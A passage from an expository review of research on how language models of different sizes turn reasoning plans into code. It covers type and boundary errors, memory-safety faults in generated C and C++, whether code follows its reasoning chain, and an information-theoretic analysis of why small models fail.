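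Type errors, too, depend on more than size. The general-purpose Llama-3-70B made 16, more than three times as many as the 32B code model. Some of the errors probably also come from tasks like the one about cones, where the model must guess the form of the input, and the 32B model may simply guess better.

Large models make index errors in Python too. On a task about a grid of numbers, GPT-4o wrote a program that used the length of the first row, eight, as the number of columns. The third row had only five numbers, so the program crashed when it tried to read a sixth.

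Jin and colleagues define type and boundary errors as those that raise an IndexError, TypeError or ValueError. These three exceptions make up 18.5% of the 7B model's failures on HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, compared with 61.5% of Jin and colleagues' split results. The split results come from different tasks and exclude tasks that both models failed.

Other studies also find that wrong answers are more common than crashes. Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2024), in *Understanding Defects in Generated Codes by Language Models*, examined HumanEval programs by two older models with 350 million and 770 million parameters. Of the 367 defects, only 4 were index errors and 2 were type errors. These models solved few tasks, and most of their programs were based on a misreading of the problem or used the wrong method. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends LiveCodeBench to other languages, reports that wrong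 answers were the most common failure for every model. Run-time errors were far more frequent in Java, C# and Go than in Python.

### Retrying after an error message

Nogueira and colleagues also gave the models feedback on failed programs and up to two more attempts. Only 4.5% of the programs with an out-of-bounds error and 7.8% of those with a type mismatch ended up passing every test. These percentages count programs that passed every test, so they don't measure the share of errors that the models repaired.

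| Original error | Passed all tests | Error or crash gone, but tests failed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | 7.8% | 58.5% | 33.7% |
| Out of bounds | 4.5% | 28.1% | 67.5% |

The models removed the type mismatch about two-thirds of the time, but the program usually had other faults. Even when the error was a missing import, which takes one line to fix, only 12.4% of programs later passed every test.

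Out-of-bounds errors were harder to repair, and only about a third of the programs stopped crashing. Some of the rest may have crashed for a new reason or no longer compiled, which Nogueira and colleagues also count as not fixed. Type errors were probably easier because a compiler usually identifies the line and the mismatched types. A crash shows where the program used a bad index, but the program may have miscalculated it much earlier. In C, the message may report only a segmentation fault, which means the program accessed memory it wasn't allowed to use. The published rates combine all the models, so they don't show how well the 7B model repaired its own errors.

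### Memory safety in C and C++

An out-of-bounds write in C or C++ can let an attacker take control of a program. Suppose a program reserves 10 bytes for a name and reads it with `scanf("%s", name)`, which doesn't limit its length. A nine-letter name fits, along with the zero that marks its end, but a 30-letter name overwrites 21 bytes beyond the array. An attacker who chooses the name controls what is written there, and may be able to change other data or make the program run the attacker's own instructions.

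Out-of-bounds reads can expose secrets. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let attackers read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) cites a 2023 ranking by MITRE, an American non-profit, of dangerous software weaknesses, which put out-of-bounds writes first and out-of-bounds reads seventh.

An array can also be too small because the program miscalculated its size. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that none of seven models consistently guarded against this in C. A typical program reserved space for *n* whole numbers with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, where each number takes 4 bytes. If the computer stores sizes in 32 bits, the result wraps around to zero at $2^{32}$. For $n = 2^{30} + 1$, the calculation gives

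$$4 \times (2^{30} + 1) = 2^{32} + 4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then writes more than a billion numbers. On average, the models' code was vulnerable in 67% of the tasks about memory allocation. Many of these faults would be hard to trigger on a modern 64-bit computer, where *n* would have to be at least $2^{62}$.

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared C++ programs written by three models of 27B to 70B parameters with human solutions to the same contest problems. They used sanitizers, which add checks to a program and report memory faults and undefined behavior as it runs. *Revelio* (2026), a paper on finding memory faults automatically, describes sanitizer reports as concrete, reproducible evidence, whereas tools that only read the code can raise false alarms.

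The sanitizers found a violation in 9.3% of the models' compiled programs and 2.6% of the human ones. Much of the gap came from integer overflow, but the models' programs also had more boundary faults overall.

| Fault, per 100 compiled programs | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow of memory reserved while running | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Overflow of a function's local array | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0.78 | 1.20 |

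The three rows add up to about 3.4 for the models and 1.4 for the humans, but a program can appear in more than one row. The models' programs also failed more tests, which explains part of the difference. After adjusting for test results and for solutions that shared a task, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues found that the models' code had about twice the odds of a violation as the humans' code.

Programs that passed every test could still have memory faults, but the order was reversed, with violations in 1.8% of the models' programs and 3.6% of the human ones. Only 19% of the models' programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones, so the models' successful programs may have been for easier tasks.

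Evidence on smaller models is weaker. *How secure is AI-generated Code* covers more than 310,000 C programs by nine models, the smallest with 7B parameters. ESBMC, a tool that searches for inputs that break a program, found a fault in at least 62.1% of the programs. In *The Illusion of Safety*, it also found a fault in 60.1% of the human-written C++ programs on which it reached a verdict. Its search includes inputs that a task may rule out, so a high rate doesn't show that generated code is unusually unsafe. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work with the tool, describes the defects in generated C as similar in kind to those in human code.

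*LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) tested more small models; eight of its ten were open models of 3B to 22B. The researchers wrote 84 prompts, each designed around a known weakness in C or C++, and examined the resulting code with tools that do not run it. This design can reveal unsafe coding patterns, but it cannot show how often ordinary programs overrun an array.

In their laptop study, Mahmud and colleagues asked models with 1.5B to 3B parameters directly for memory-safe C++. By keyword count, the share of reasoning steps that mentioned memory or resources rose from 0.5% to 3.2%, but they could not confirm this by hand. They found no clear difference in safety when they checked the usable code with ESBMC, but there was too little of it for a reliable comparison.

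## Whether the code does what the reasoning says

Reasoning-to-code fidelity is how closely the code follows the reasoning chain. A partial implementation has low fidelity. A program can have high fidelity and still be wrong if the chain it follows ended too early.

### Fidelity, correctness and faithfulness

Suppose the price-averaging program must return zero for an empty list. The reasoning and the code can each get this rule right or wrong.

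| Chain's rule for an empty list | What the code does | Correct program? | Follows the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return zero | Returns zero | Yes | Yes |
| Return zero | Crashes | No | No |
| Return None | Returns zero | Yes | No |
| Return None | Returns None | No | Yes |

Testing catches both wrong programs but doesn't show which one needs a better plan and which needs better code. The third program passes, so its false explanation may go unnoticed until a programmer relies on it.

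Fidelity also differs from what researchers usually mean by the faithfulness of reasoning, which concerns how the model arrived at its answer. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful process as one in which the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning chain. Ordinary language models don't meet this standard, because they can still read the instruction while writing the answer. A model trained on thousands of averaging functions might write the check for an empty list regardless of what its chain contained. If the chain also included the check, fidelity would be high even though the chain didn't influence the code.

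Researchers can test fidelity just by comparing the chain with the code, but to test faithfulness they have to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. Bypassing the chain can be useful, since it lets a model write a correct program after a mistake in its reasoning.

### Supplying a correct plan

One way to measure how faithfully code follows reasoning is to give a model a correct plan and test the code it writes. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models this way on 83 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote C++ programs from the problem alone, from a plan it had written first, and from a plan by the person who set or tested the problem. The table shows how many problems each of five models solved, calculated from the published percentages.

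| Model | No plan | Own plan | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympicCoder-7B | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 11 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 38 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 57 | 69 |

Size alone doesn't determine how well a model can turn a plan into a program. Even with a correct plan, Qwen3-8B failed 63 problems and OlympicCoder-7B failed 74, while Llama-3.1-405B, which has about 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, failed 70.

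The expert plan helped GPT-5 solve 13 more problems and Qwen3-8B solve 7 more. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, plans helped the smaller models and slightly hurt the larger ones. The contest problems are much harder than most tasks in that experiment, so GPT-5 had more room to improve. Qwen3-8B may often have been unable to write the program even with the method.

Hadhoud and colleagues attribute every failure with an expert plan to implementation. That probably overstates how often implementation is at fault, because a contest explanation describes the algorithm and why it works but leaves many details to the programmer. A model may misunderstand the plan or fill in a missing detail wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 solved two more problems with its own plans than with the experts', so an expert plan is not necessarily the best one for a model.

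### Right reasoning with wrong code

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, had people judge whether models' reasoning was right. The three models, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were not small. Each attempted 230 Python functions from real projects and 111 requests for new features in open-source software, which produced 1,023 pairs of a reasoning chain and a program. Of these programs, 210 passed their tests, although the abstract describes all 1,023 as failures.

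| | Code passed | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right | 185 | 56 |
| Reasoning wrong | 25 | 757 |

Zhang and colleagues report that 18.5% of the programs with correct reasoning were wrong, but their counts work out to 23% (56 of 241). They also found that 11.9% of the passing programs (25 of 210) had faulty reasoning.

When the reasoning was correct, the code still failed in 12 of 182 cases (7%) for the single functions and in 44 of 59 cases (75%) for the new features. A new feature often requires coordinated changes to several files, so even a correct outline leaves far more to get wrong. The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, so it is a poor guide to how often models depart from their reasoning in general.

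Zhang and colleagues say that models write wrong code after correct reasoning mainly because they don't follow the steps in their own chains. The researchers don't break down the 56 cases by cause, so we can't tell how many lacked a check. They think that when the reasoning was wrong but the code was right, the model used its own knowledge and the surrounding context to correct the mistake.

Problems with the task description accounted for 53.6% of the causes of faulty reasoning, and problems within the reasoning chain for 40.1%. In one case, a function had to check whether a certain module was available, but the description didn't name the module, so the model used the placeholder `c_optimizations_module_name` and the program failed. Within the chain, the most common fault was failing to handle all boundary cases.

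Another task was to write settings to a file, creating any missing folders first. The model's six-step plan included checking whether the file existed, writing the contents and setting the permissions, but not creating missing folders. A program that follows this plan exactly will fail when the folder is missing. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure to understand an implicit requirement, although the prompt explicitly included the instruction to create folders as needed.

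The annotators had the test results of the failed programs when they judged the reasoning, which may have influenced their judgments. For DeepSeek-R1 on the single functions, they judged the reasoning right in all 70 cases where the code passed and wrong in all 160 where it failed. Without the test results, their judgments would probably not have matched the outcomes perfectly. If failed tests led annotators to mark correct reasoning as wrong, more than 56 programs may have departed from a correct plan.

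### Judging whether code follows a plan

Comparing a chain with a program does not always show whether they match. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the chain included a step to remove the trailing separator from a file path. The code used Python's `rstrip`, which removes every separator at the end, so a path ending in two slashes lost both. The task apparently required the program to remove only one. Both the step and the task description can be read either way, so it is unclear whether the model misread the task, departed from its plan or did neither.

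In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether a 32B model's programs carried out the stated plan and whether the plan was sound. Two of the researchers then checked the results, and their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The team describes the gap between reasoning and implementation as small but important, though they discarded the mismatched pairs without saying how many there were.

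A program can seem right only because the tests are weak. In one of their examples, a 7B model had to write a program that checks whether a number is a perfect square, and its reasoning didn't consider negative numbers. The program passed MBPP's basic tests but failed the extra tests in MBPP+. With only the basic tests, this would look like wrong reasoning with right code, when in fact both were wrong.

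A model can also score fidelity numerically. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) rated programs on six qualities, including how closely they followed pseudocode, a plan written in the form of a program. The paper's own system scored 4.78 overall, compared with 4.31 for the best alternative. The overall score also covers qualities such as clarity and relevance, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from following the plan more closely.

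### Checks that small models promise

Mahmud and colleagues tested fidelity in much smaller models by having them write C++ from 166 sections of 11 public requirements documents, including specifications for a password manager, a police case-management system and a web store. The four models were Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 3B, OpenCoder-1.5B and DeepCoder-1.5B.

For each section, the model first planned up to five functions. It then wrote them one at a time, with three to six steps of reasoning before the code for each. Every model did this once with a general prompt that began "Write C++ code" and once with a secure prompt. The secure prompt called for "secure, robust, and defensive" code with input validation, memory safety and safe handling of resources. The rest of the instructions were the same. In total, the models wrote 5,145 functions.

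The secure prompt raised the share of reasoning steps with security content from 7.1% to 18.1%, or to 16.2% after Mahmud and colleagues removed phrases that repeated the prompt. Much of the added security content seems to have been general caution, because it increased about as much for requirements unrelated to security as for those that mentioned things like passwords or encryption. The share of steps that referred to specific code, such as a function name, fell from 46.5% to 38.2%.

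Mahmud and colleagues then compared the reasoning with the code. They counted the reasoning for a function as mentioning a check if it contained words such as "validate", "verify" or "null". They searched the code for patterns that usually indicate a check, such as a test for an empty value or a comparison that leads to an early return.

| Measure | General prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 1,982 | 2,020 |
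| Functions with a recognized check | 22.9% | 39.2% |
| Functions whose reasoning mentions a check | 966 | 1,372 |
| Of these, share with no recognized check | 66.5% | 50.1% |
| Functions whose reasoning mentions no check | 1,016 | 648 |
| Of these, share with a recognized check | 12.9% | 16.7% |

Functions were two to three times as likely to have a check if the reasoning mentioned one, so the reasoning predicts the code to some extent. But even with the secure prompt, half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check had no recognized check.

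The secure prompt lowered the rate of missing checks but led the models to mention checks more often. As a result, the number of functions with a mentioned check that the search didn't find rose slightly, from about 642 to 687, which was about a third of all functions in both cases. A programmer who trusted the reasoning would therefore have been wrong about roughly the same number of functions with either prompt.

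We can also work out how much of the increase in checks came from the change in reasoning. Let *m* be the share of functions whose reasoning mentions a check. Let *a* be the share of those functions that have a check in the code, and *b* the same share for the remaining functions. Then

$$\text{share of all functions with a check} = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

With the general prompt, *m* was 48.7%, *a* was 33.5% and *b* was 12.9%. The secure prompt raised *m* to 67.9%. If it had changed nothing else, the share of functions with a check would have risen from 22.9% to only 26.9%. The actual share was 39.2%, so about three-quarters of the increase came from more frequent checks among functions with the same kind of reasoning.

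This suggests that the secure prompt affected the code directly as well as through the reasoning, which is the shortcut that Wang and colleagues describe. But the calculation only measures whether the reasoning mentioned a check. The secure prompt may also have made the reasoning about checks more detailed, which could explain some of the difference.

The evidence about size is mixed. With the secure prompt, among functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, the search found no check in 66% of those written by Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 45% of those written by the 3B version. But the rate for DeepCoder, which also has 1.5B parameters, was 42%, slightly lower than the 3B model's. With the general prompt, the two Qwen models' rates differed by only 4 percentage points.

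### The function that always returns true

Mahmud and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with the secure prompt. The model had to write a function to validate the HTML content of a website. In its reasoning, it planned to parse the page, make sure it was well formed and scan it for harmful content. It also named software libraries for these jobs. The body of the function contained only comments and this line:

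```cpp
return true;
```

The function compiles and accepts every page, including harmful ones. This is more dangerous than a missing function, which would stop the program from building. The rest of the program would treat a harmful page as safe, and anyone who read only the reasoning would probably believe it was safe too.

### What the keyword search can miss

The figures for missing checks come entirely from matching words and code patterns. Mahmud and colleagues had two people label 150 reasoning steps and 100 functions by hand, but they didn't have them verify whether the checks mentioned in the reasoning appeared in the code. The 66.5% and 50.1% figures are therefore rough estimates.

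Some search errors would make the models look worse than they were. The search counts "ensure" as a mention of a check, so it would count a step such as "ensure that the function returns the total", which describes no validation. The annotators had already rejected "ensure" as too general to indicate security content, and Mahmud and colleagues removed it from their list of security terms but kept it in this search. The search could also miss a check that the program does include, if one function relies on another to validate its input.

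Other errors would make the models look better. If the reasoning includes a check that a password is long enough but the code only tests whether a list is empty, the search still counts a match. It also accepts any use of C++'s `find()`, which programs often use for ordinary lookups.

The hand labels provide some support for the change in reasoning. The annotators agreed with most of the steps that the revised keyword list marked as security content, but the list missed more than half of the steps they found. In their sample, the secure prompt raised security content by 24 to 27 percentage points according to the hand labels, compared with 9 according to the keyword list. People also found the code hard to judge, and agreed only moderately on whether a function did what it was meant to do (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

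### Unfinished functions and compiler feedback

Many functions were too incomplete for a missing check to matter. Under either prompt, about 28% were stubs: they were empty, contained only trivial code such as a fixed return value, or had a placeholder in place of the logic. Only 51% of functions had recognizable logic with the general prompt, and 58% with the secure one. The comparison with the reasoning excluded empty functions and those with only placeholder comments, but included functions like the HTML one, which has a return statement.

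Mahmud and colleagues then ran two rounds of repair. If a function had compiler errors, the model received the errors and its own code. If it was missing or empty, the model received the original instructions again. The table shows the share of sections that were usable, meaning they compiled and had no stubs. It combines both Qwen models and OpenCoder.

| Prompt | First attempt | After one round | After two rounds |
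|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8.4% | 14.1% | 17.5% |
| Secure | 7.6% | 11.7% | 13.9% |

Most of the gain came from filling in missing code. The share of planned functions that were missing or stubs fell from 28.1% to 16.5% with the general prompt and from 29.3% to 18.0% with the secure one. The models were much less successful at fixing compiler errors. The share of sections that compiled rose from 16.5% to 20.5% with the general prompt and barely changed with the secure one.

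The results also varied by model. With the general prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from 23 usable sections out of 166 to 47. The number of OpenCoder sections that compiled fell from 33 to 24, because new code for a stub sometimes broke a file that had worked. DeepCoder, which took about four hours per round for each prompt, ended with 5 usable sections with the general prompt and 1 with the secure one.

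Compiler feedback can't reveal that a function lacks a check described in the reasoning. The HTML function had a body and no compiler errors, so the repair procedure apparently gave the model no reason to change it. Mahmud and colleagues didn't analyze the reasoning from the repair rounds, so it is unknown whether the code matched the reasoning more closely after repair.

### A missing import

Some necessary steps are missing from the reasoning because programmers take them for granted. Jin and colleagues give an example from HumanEval task 144, in which a function receives two fractions as text and must decide whether their product is a whole number. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B canceled common factors using `math.gcd`, Python's function for finding the greatest common divisor, but never imported the math module. This short function has the same fault:

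```python
def simplify(x, n):
    a, b = map(int, x.split("/"))
    c, d = map(int, n.split("/"))
    g = math.gcd(a, d)
    h = math.gcd(c, b)
    top = (a // g) * (c // h)
    bottom = (b // h) * (d // g)
    return top % bottom == 0
```

For the fractions 7/10 and 10/2, the function should cancel the two 10s, leaving 7/2. That isn't a whole number, so the right answer is false. Instead, Python stops with a NameError at the first use of `math`. Adding `import math` at the top fixes the program. The cancellation is unnecessary, since `(a * c) % (b * d) == 0` gives the same answer without an import.

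Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also used the greatest common divisor, but it included the line `from math import gcd`, and its program passed.

Jin and colleagues classify the 32B model's error as reasoning-execution misalignment, in which the code may contain every step in the plan and still not run. The function above, for example, omits nothing from a plan to "cancel common factors and test the remainder." In the second-smallest task, by contrast, the 7B model dropped a check that the plan specified.

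Misalignment also covers wrong names and signatures. Avoiding these errors takes different information from including the right import, which requires knowing which Python functions need one. A model has to keep variable names consistent with the code it has already written, but it can usually just copy the correct signature from the task. A more detailed plan could prompt a model to import a module, but it would do less to prevent a variable's name from changing halfway through a program.

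This fault was far more common in the smaller models (32 cases to 5), but in the import case, the only one Jin and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model failed and the smaller one succeeded. They blame overly elaborate reasoning, as they do for the largest Qwen3 model.

One program isn't enough to support that explanation. It is also unclear whether the cancellation method came from GPT-5-Mini's plan or from the 32B model. If the plan called for canceling factors, the 32B model followed it but left out an import. Otherwise, the 32B model introduced a more complicated method than it needed.

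Results from other tasks also cast doubt on whether small models are especially likely to leave names undefined. On HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, the 32B model had slightly more NameErrors than the 7B one. Jin and colleagues don't break down the small models' misalignment errors in their sample, which may have been mostly wrong signatures or other mismatches.

Undefined names were a much bigger problem for the smallest models in the C++ study. Mahmud and colleagues asked each model to declare the data types that its functions would share, but neither Qwen model did so for any section. Their functions then used types that didn't exist, such as `Voucher`. An undeclared type or name caused the first error in 68% to 70% of the sections that failed to compile for the 1.5B Qwen model, and in 51% to 54% for the 3B one. The requirements described vouchers in ordinary language, but the models had to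 decide what data a voucher should contain, and they usually wrote the functions without doing so.

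## Whether limited capacity is the cause

Jin and colleagues give one explanation for dropped checks, unsafe indexes and missing imports, which is that a small model lacks the capacity to extract everything a plan contains. They don't set out their argument in steps, but it comes down to this:

1. Given the same plan, small models fail more often than large ones.
2. They fail because they don't carry out the plan's steps.
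3. The plan contained the information that the program needed.
4. The small and large models differ only in size.
5. So limited size causes the failures.

### Support and objections for each step

The evidence that small models fail more often is fairly good. The larger model clearly did better in two of Jin and colleagues' three pairs, though the Qwen3 pair came out even. Small models also wrote a higher share of insecure programs in Rawal and colleagues' tests. Jin and colleagues explain the Qwen3 result by saying that very large models overinterpret their plans. But if limited capacity hurts small models and overinterpretation hurts very large ones, the theory can explain the result whichever model does better.

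It is less clear that small models fail by leaving out steps. The best example is the 7B model, which left out a test for infinity that the plan called for. Mismatches between correct reasoning and code were also distinctive of small models, but most of their failures came from type and boundary errors, which were not distinctive. A program that attempts every step of its plan can still crash on a bad index.

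Whenever only the larger model passed, it had written a working program from the same plan, so the plan must have been adequate in one sense. But the larger model may have filled gaps in the plan, as GPT-5 did when it grew the list in the sorted-list task. Jin and colleagues also recommend that plans for small models include reminders to import the required modules, which makes sense only if the existing plans tend to leave imports out.

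Size is nearly the only difference between the two Qwen2.5-Coder models, but not between the two GPT models. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the models' training data, so they focus their conclusions on comparisons of prompting methods within a single model. The argument about size compares different models, so differences in training data could still affect it.

Even a perfect comparison between models of different sizes would show only that size matters, not why. A larger model may be able to represent something that a smaller one can't, or it may learn more from the same training text. Pipis and colleagues' graph-searching network, for example, was large enough to represent the right solution but never learned it.

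### What mutual information measures

Jin and colleagues support the capacity explanation with information theory. They measure the value of a plan *C* for a task *X* and its correct program *Y* by conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty about the program when the task is known. The second is the uncertainty when the plan is known too, so the difference is how much knowing the plan reduces that uncertainty.

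This quantity depends only on how tasks, plans and correct programs are statistically related, not on the model that uses the plan. It is therefore the same for a 7B model and a 32B one, and can't explain why one passes and the other fails. Jin and colleagues note that a plan improves a model's predictions by exactly this amount "under an optimal decoder", but the capacity explanation assumes that a small model is not an optimal decoder.

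Mutual information also can't be negative. Knowing more never increases uncertainty on average, because an ideal predictor can ignore anything unhelpful. A particular plan may increase uncertainty, but other plans must reduce it enough to offset the increase. Jin and colleagues nonetheless write in several places that poor reasoning can raise $H(Y \mid X, C)$, and use this to explain why some plans lower a model's score.

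What a poor plan can raise is the model's cross-entropy, which measures how badly its predictions fit the correct programs. If *p* is the true distribution of programs and *q* is the model's prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X, C)\right] = H(Y \mid X, C) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with *q* when the true distribution is *p*. It is zero when *q* matches *p* and grows as the model puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under *p*.

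For example, suppose several price-averaging tasks don't specify the result for an empty list. The hidden tests require zero for half of the tasks and None for the other half, so the task alone leaves one bit of uncertainty. Each plan states one of the two rules, and the model gives the plan's rule a probability of 90%.

| Plans with the right rule | Entropy given the plan | Mutual information | Model's cross-entropy |
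|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 bits | 1.74 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 3.00 bits |

Plans that are right half the time provide no information. They don't raise the entropy above one bit, but they raise the model's cross-entropy to 1.74 bits because the model relies on them. Plans that are wrong 90% of the time contain as much information as plans that are right 90% of the time, since an ideal predictor would reverse their predictions. But a model that relies on them does much worse than it would with no plan.

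The same approach shows when a plan helps a real model. Let $D_0$ be the average divergence without the plan and $D_1$ the divergence with it. The reduction in cross-entropy is

$$\text{gain} = I(Y; C \mid X) + D_0 - D_1$$

The plan does harm when it increases the divergence by more than the information it supplies.

Jin and colleagues base their claim that bad plans raise entropy on short plans written by a specially trained 7B model. These averaged 150 tokens, compared with 380 for GPT-5-Mini's plans in the same template. On a version of HumanEval in 12 languages, the short plans lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points compared with no plan. This is good evidence that the plans misled the models, but it doesn't show that entropy rose.

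With poor plans, GPT-5 lost 4.6 points and Qwen3-Coder-30B lost 4.7, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost only 2.6 and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 0.9. These results don't fit Jin and colleagues' further suggestion that poor plans harm small models more because they can't filter out bad advice.

### The limit set by a plan's length

Jin and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much information a plan can supply. For a plan of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

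$$I(Y; C \mid X) \le L \log_2 V$$

With 380 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the limit is

$$380 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 380 \times 17.2 \approx 6{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

This limit is far higher than a short program needs. Choosing between zero and None for an empty list takes at most one bit, so a plan that settled 50 such choices would use less than 1% of the limit. A plan could reach the limit only if every token were equally likely whatever came before, and it would then look like gibberish. Jin and colleagues write that GPT-5 approaches the limit, but they didn't estimate mutual information for any plan, and they describe their analysis as conceptual. The formula for the limit also doesn't include model size, so it can't show that a plan is too much for a small model.

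### Usable information

A better measure would account for what a particular kind of model can do with a plan. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original text. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, but the message is almost useless to anyone else.

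Their definition starts with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that someone is allowed to use. For a 7B model, this could be every model that can be made by changing its 7 billion parameters. The uncertainty that remains is the cross-entropy of the best predictor in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

The symbol inf means the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the amount by which an input reduces this uncertainty. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what one input adds to another. Applied to a plan, it becomes

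$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, C)$$

If the family includes every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the same plan can have a different value for a 7B model than for a 32B one.

The definition makes it possible to separate capacity from training. A trained model is just one member of its family, and not necessarily the best. Its cross-entropy with a plan is the sum of three parts, none of which can be negative:

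- the uncertainty that the plan leaves even for an ideal predictor, $H(Y \mid X, C)$
- the extra uncertainty for the best possible model of that size, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$
- the difference between that best model and the one that training actually produced

A program can lack a step, such as growing the list, because the plan never mentions it, because the model lacks capacity, or because its training was poor or unsuitable. Jin and colleagues compared only models that were already trained, so the scores combine the effects of all three causes. To separate them, researchers could train both the 7B model and the larger one further on plans and matching programs. If the 7B model caught up, the original gap came mostly from training. If a gap remained, it would point to capacity, although the training method might also have failed to find the best settings.

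Xu and colleagues also show that computation, such as decrypting a message, can create usable information even though it can't create ordinary information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes a similar point about features calculated from existing data, which add no new information but can be easier for a model to use. In the sorted-list task, an ideal predictor that knew Python could work out from "shift elements right" that the list must grow first. Writing that step out would add little for such a predictor, but it might determine whether a small model gets the code right.

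Usable information can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require each family of predictors to include some that ignore the input. A trained model may be unable to ignore a bad plan, so its score can still fall. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the value for a single example can be negative, which means the model would have done better on that example without the input.

A larger family always has equal or lower uncertainty, but the plan isn't always more useful to it. A large model may need the plan less, which could be why plans helped all three smaller models and none of the larger ones when the results for the four collections in Jin and colleagues' size comparison are combined. But on the 12-language version of HumanEval, GPT-5-Mini's plans raised the 32B Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 5.7 points and the 7B version's by only 1.7.

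### Small errors over many steps

A small model could also fail more often because it is slightly less reliable at each step, even if it hasn't reached any limit on how much of a plan it can handle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of this. If the probability of carrying out each step is *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability of carrying out all *t* steps is $p^t$.

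| Success at each step | All six steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 69 |
| 95% | 74% | 14 |
| 90% | 53% | 7 |

The last column is $t = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$, the solution to $p^t = 0.5$, rounded up. A model that is 4 percentage points less reliable at each step fails a six-step plan more than four times as often.

The difference between real models could be smaller still. With plans, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 86.0% of HumanEval and the 32B version passed 90.9%. If every plan had six steps and every failure came from a single dropped step, those scores would require success rates of 97.5% and 98.4% at each step. These assumptions are too simple, but the calculation shows that a difference of less than one percentage point per step could produce the whole gap.

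If each step has the same chance of being dropped, the missing steps should be spread across the plan, whereas if the language model stops before finishing the plan, they should all come at the end. Some random omissions will also fall at the end. When *p* is 95%, about 15% of the faulty six-step programs would look truncated by chance.

The second-smallest program is therefore not enough to settle the question, even though its missing test belonged near the end. It also fits strict truncation poorly, because the 7B model went on to finish the program. The test may have been easy to skip because it was a check rather than because it came late. An experiment could separate these explanations by putting similar checks at the beginning, middle and end of many plans and counting how often the code left out the check at each position. Jin and colleagues don't report where in the plan the missing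 steps fell.

### Where models lose steps in arithmetic

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement, which uses arithmetic. The study gave 15 models a complete procedure and two starting numbers. The procedures had 5 to 95 steps, and a typical step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier results. The average share of correct first answers fell from 63% for the shortest procedures to 20% for the longest.

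To measure omissions, the researchers counted the step labels in each output and classed the output as under-executed if there were too few. They also checked each intermediate value and classified the first mistake. This second check can distinguish a skipped step from a trace that ends early, because later values follow a skipped step. The table covers the ten models that showed their working in at least half of their outputs. Its DeepSeek-R1 models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

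| Model | Correct answers | Rise in under-execution from 5 to 95 steps | First mistake was a skipped step | First mistake was ending early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 3.9% | 17.3 points | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.6% | 53.8 points | 13.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 19.7% | 45.8 points | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 49.0% | 23.4 points | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 46.4% | 9.0 points | 1.5% | 0.9% |
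| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 31.0% | 16.5 points | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 17.6 points | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 47.2% | 38.1 points | 0.2% | 3.4% |
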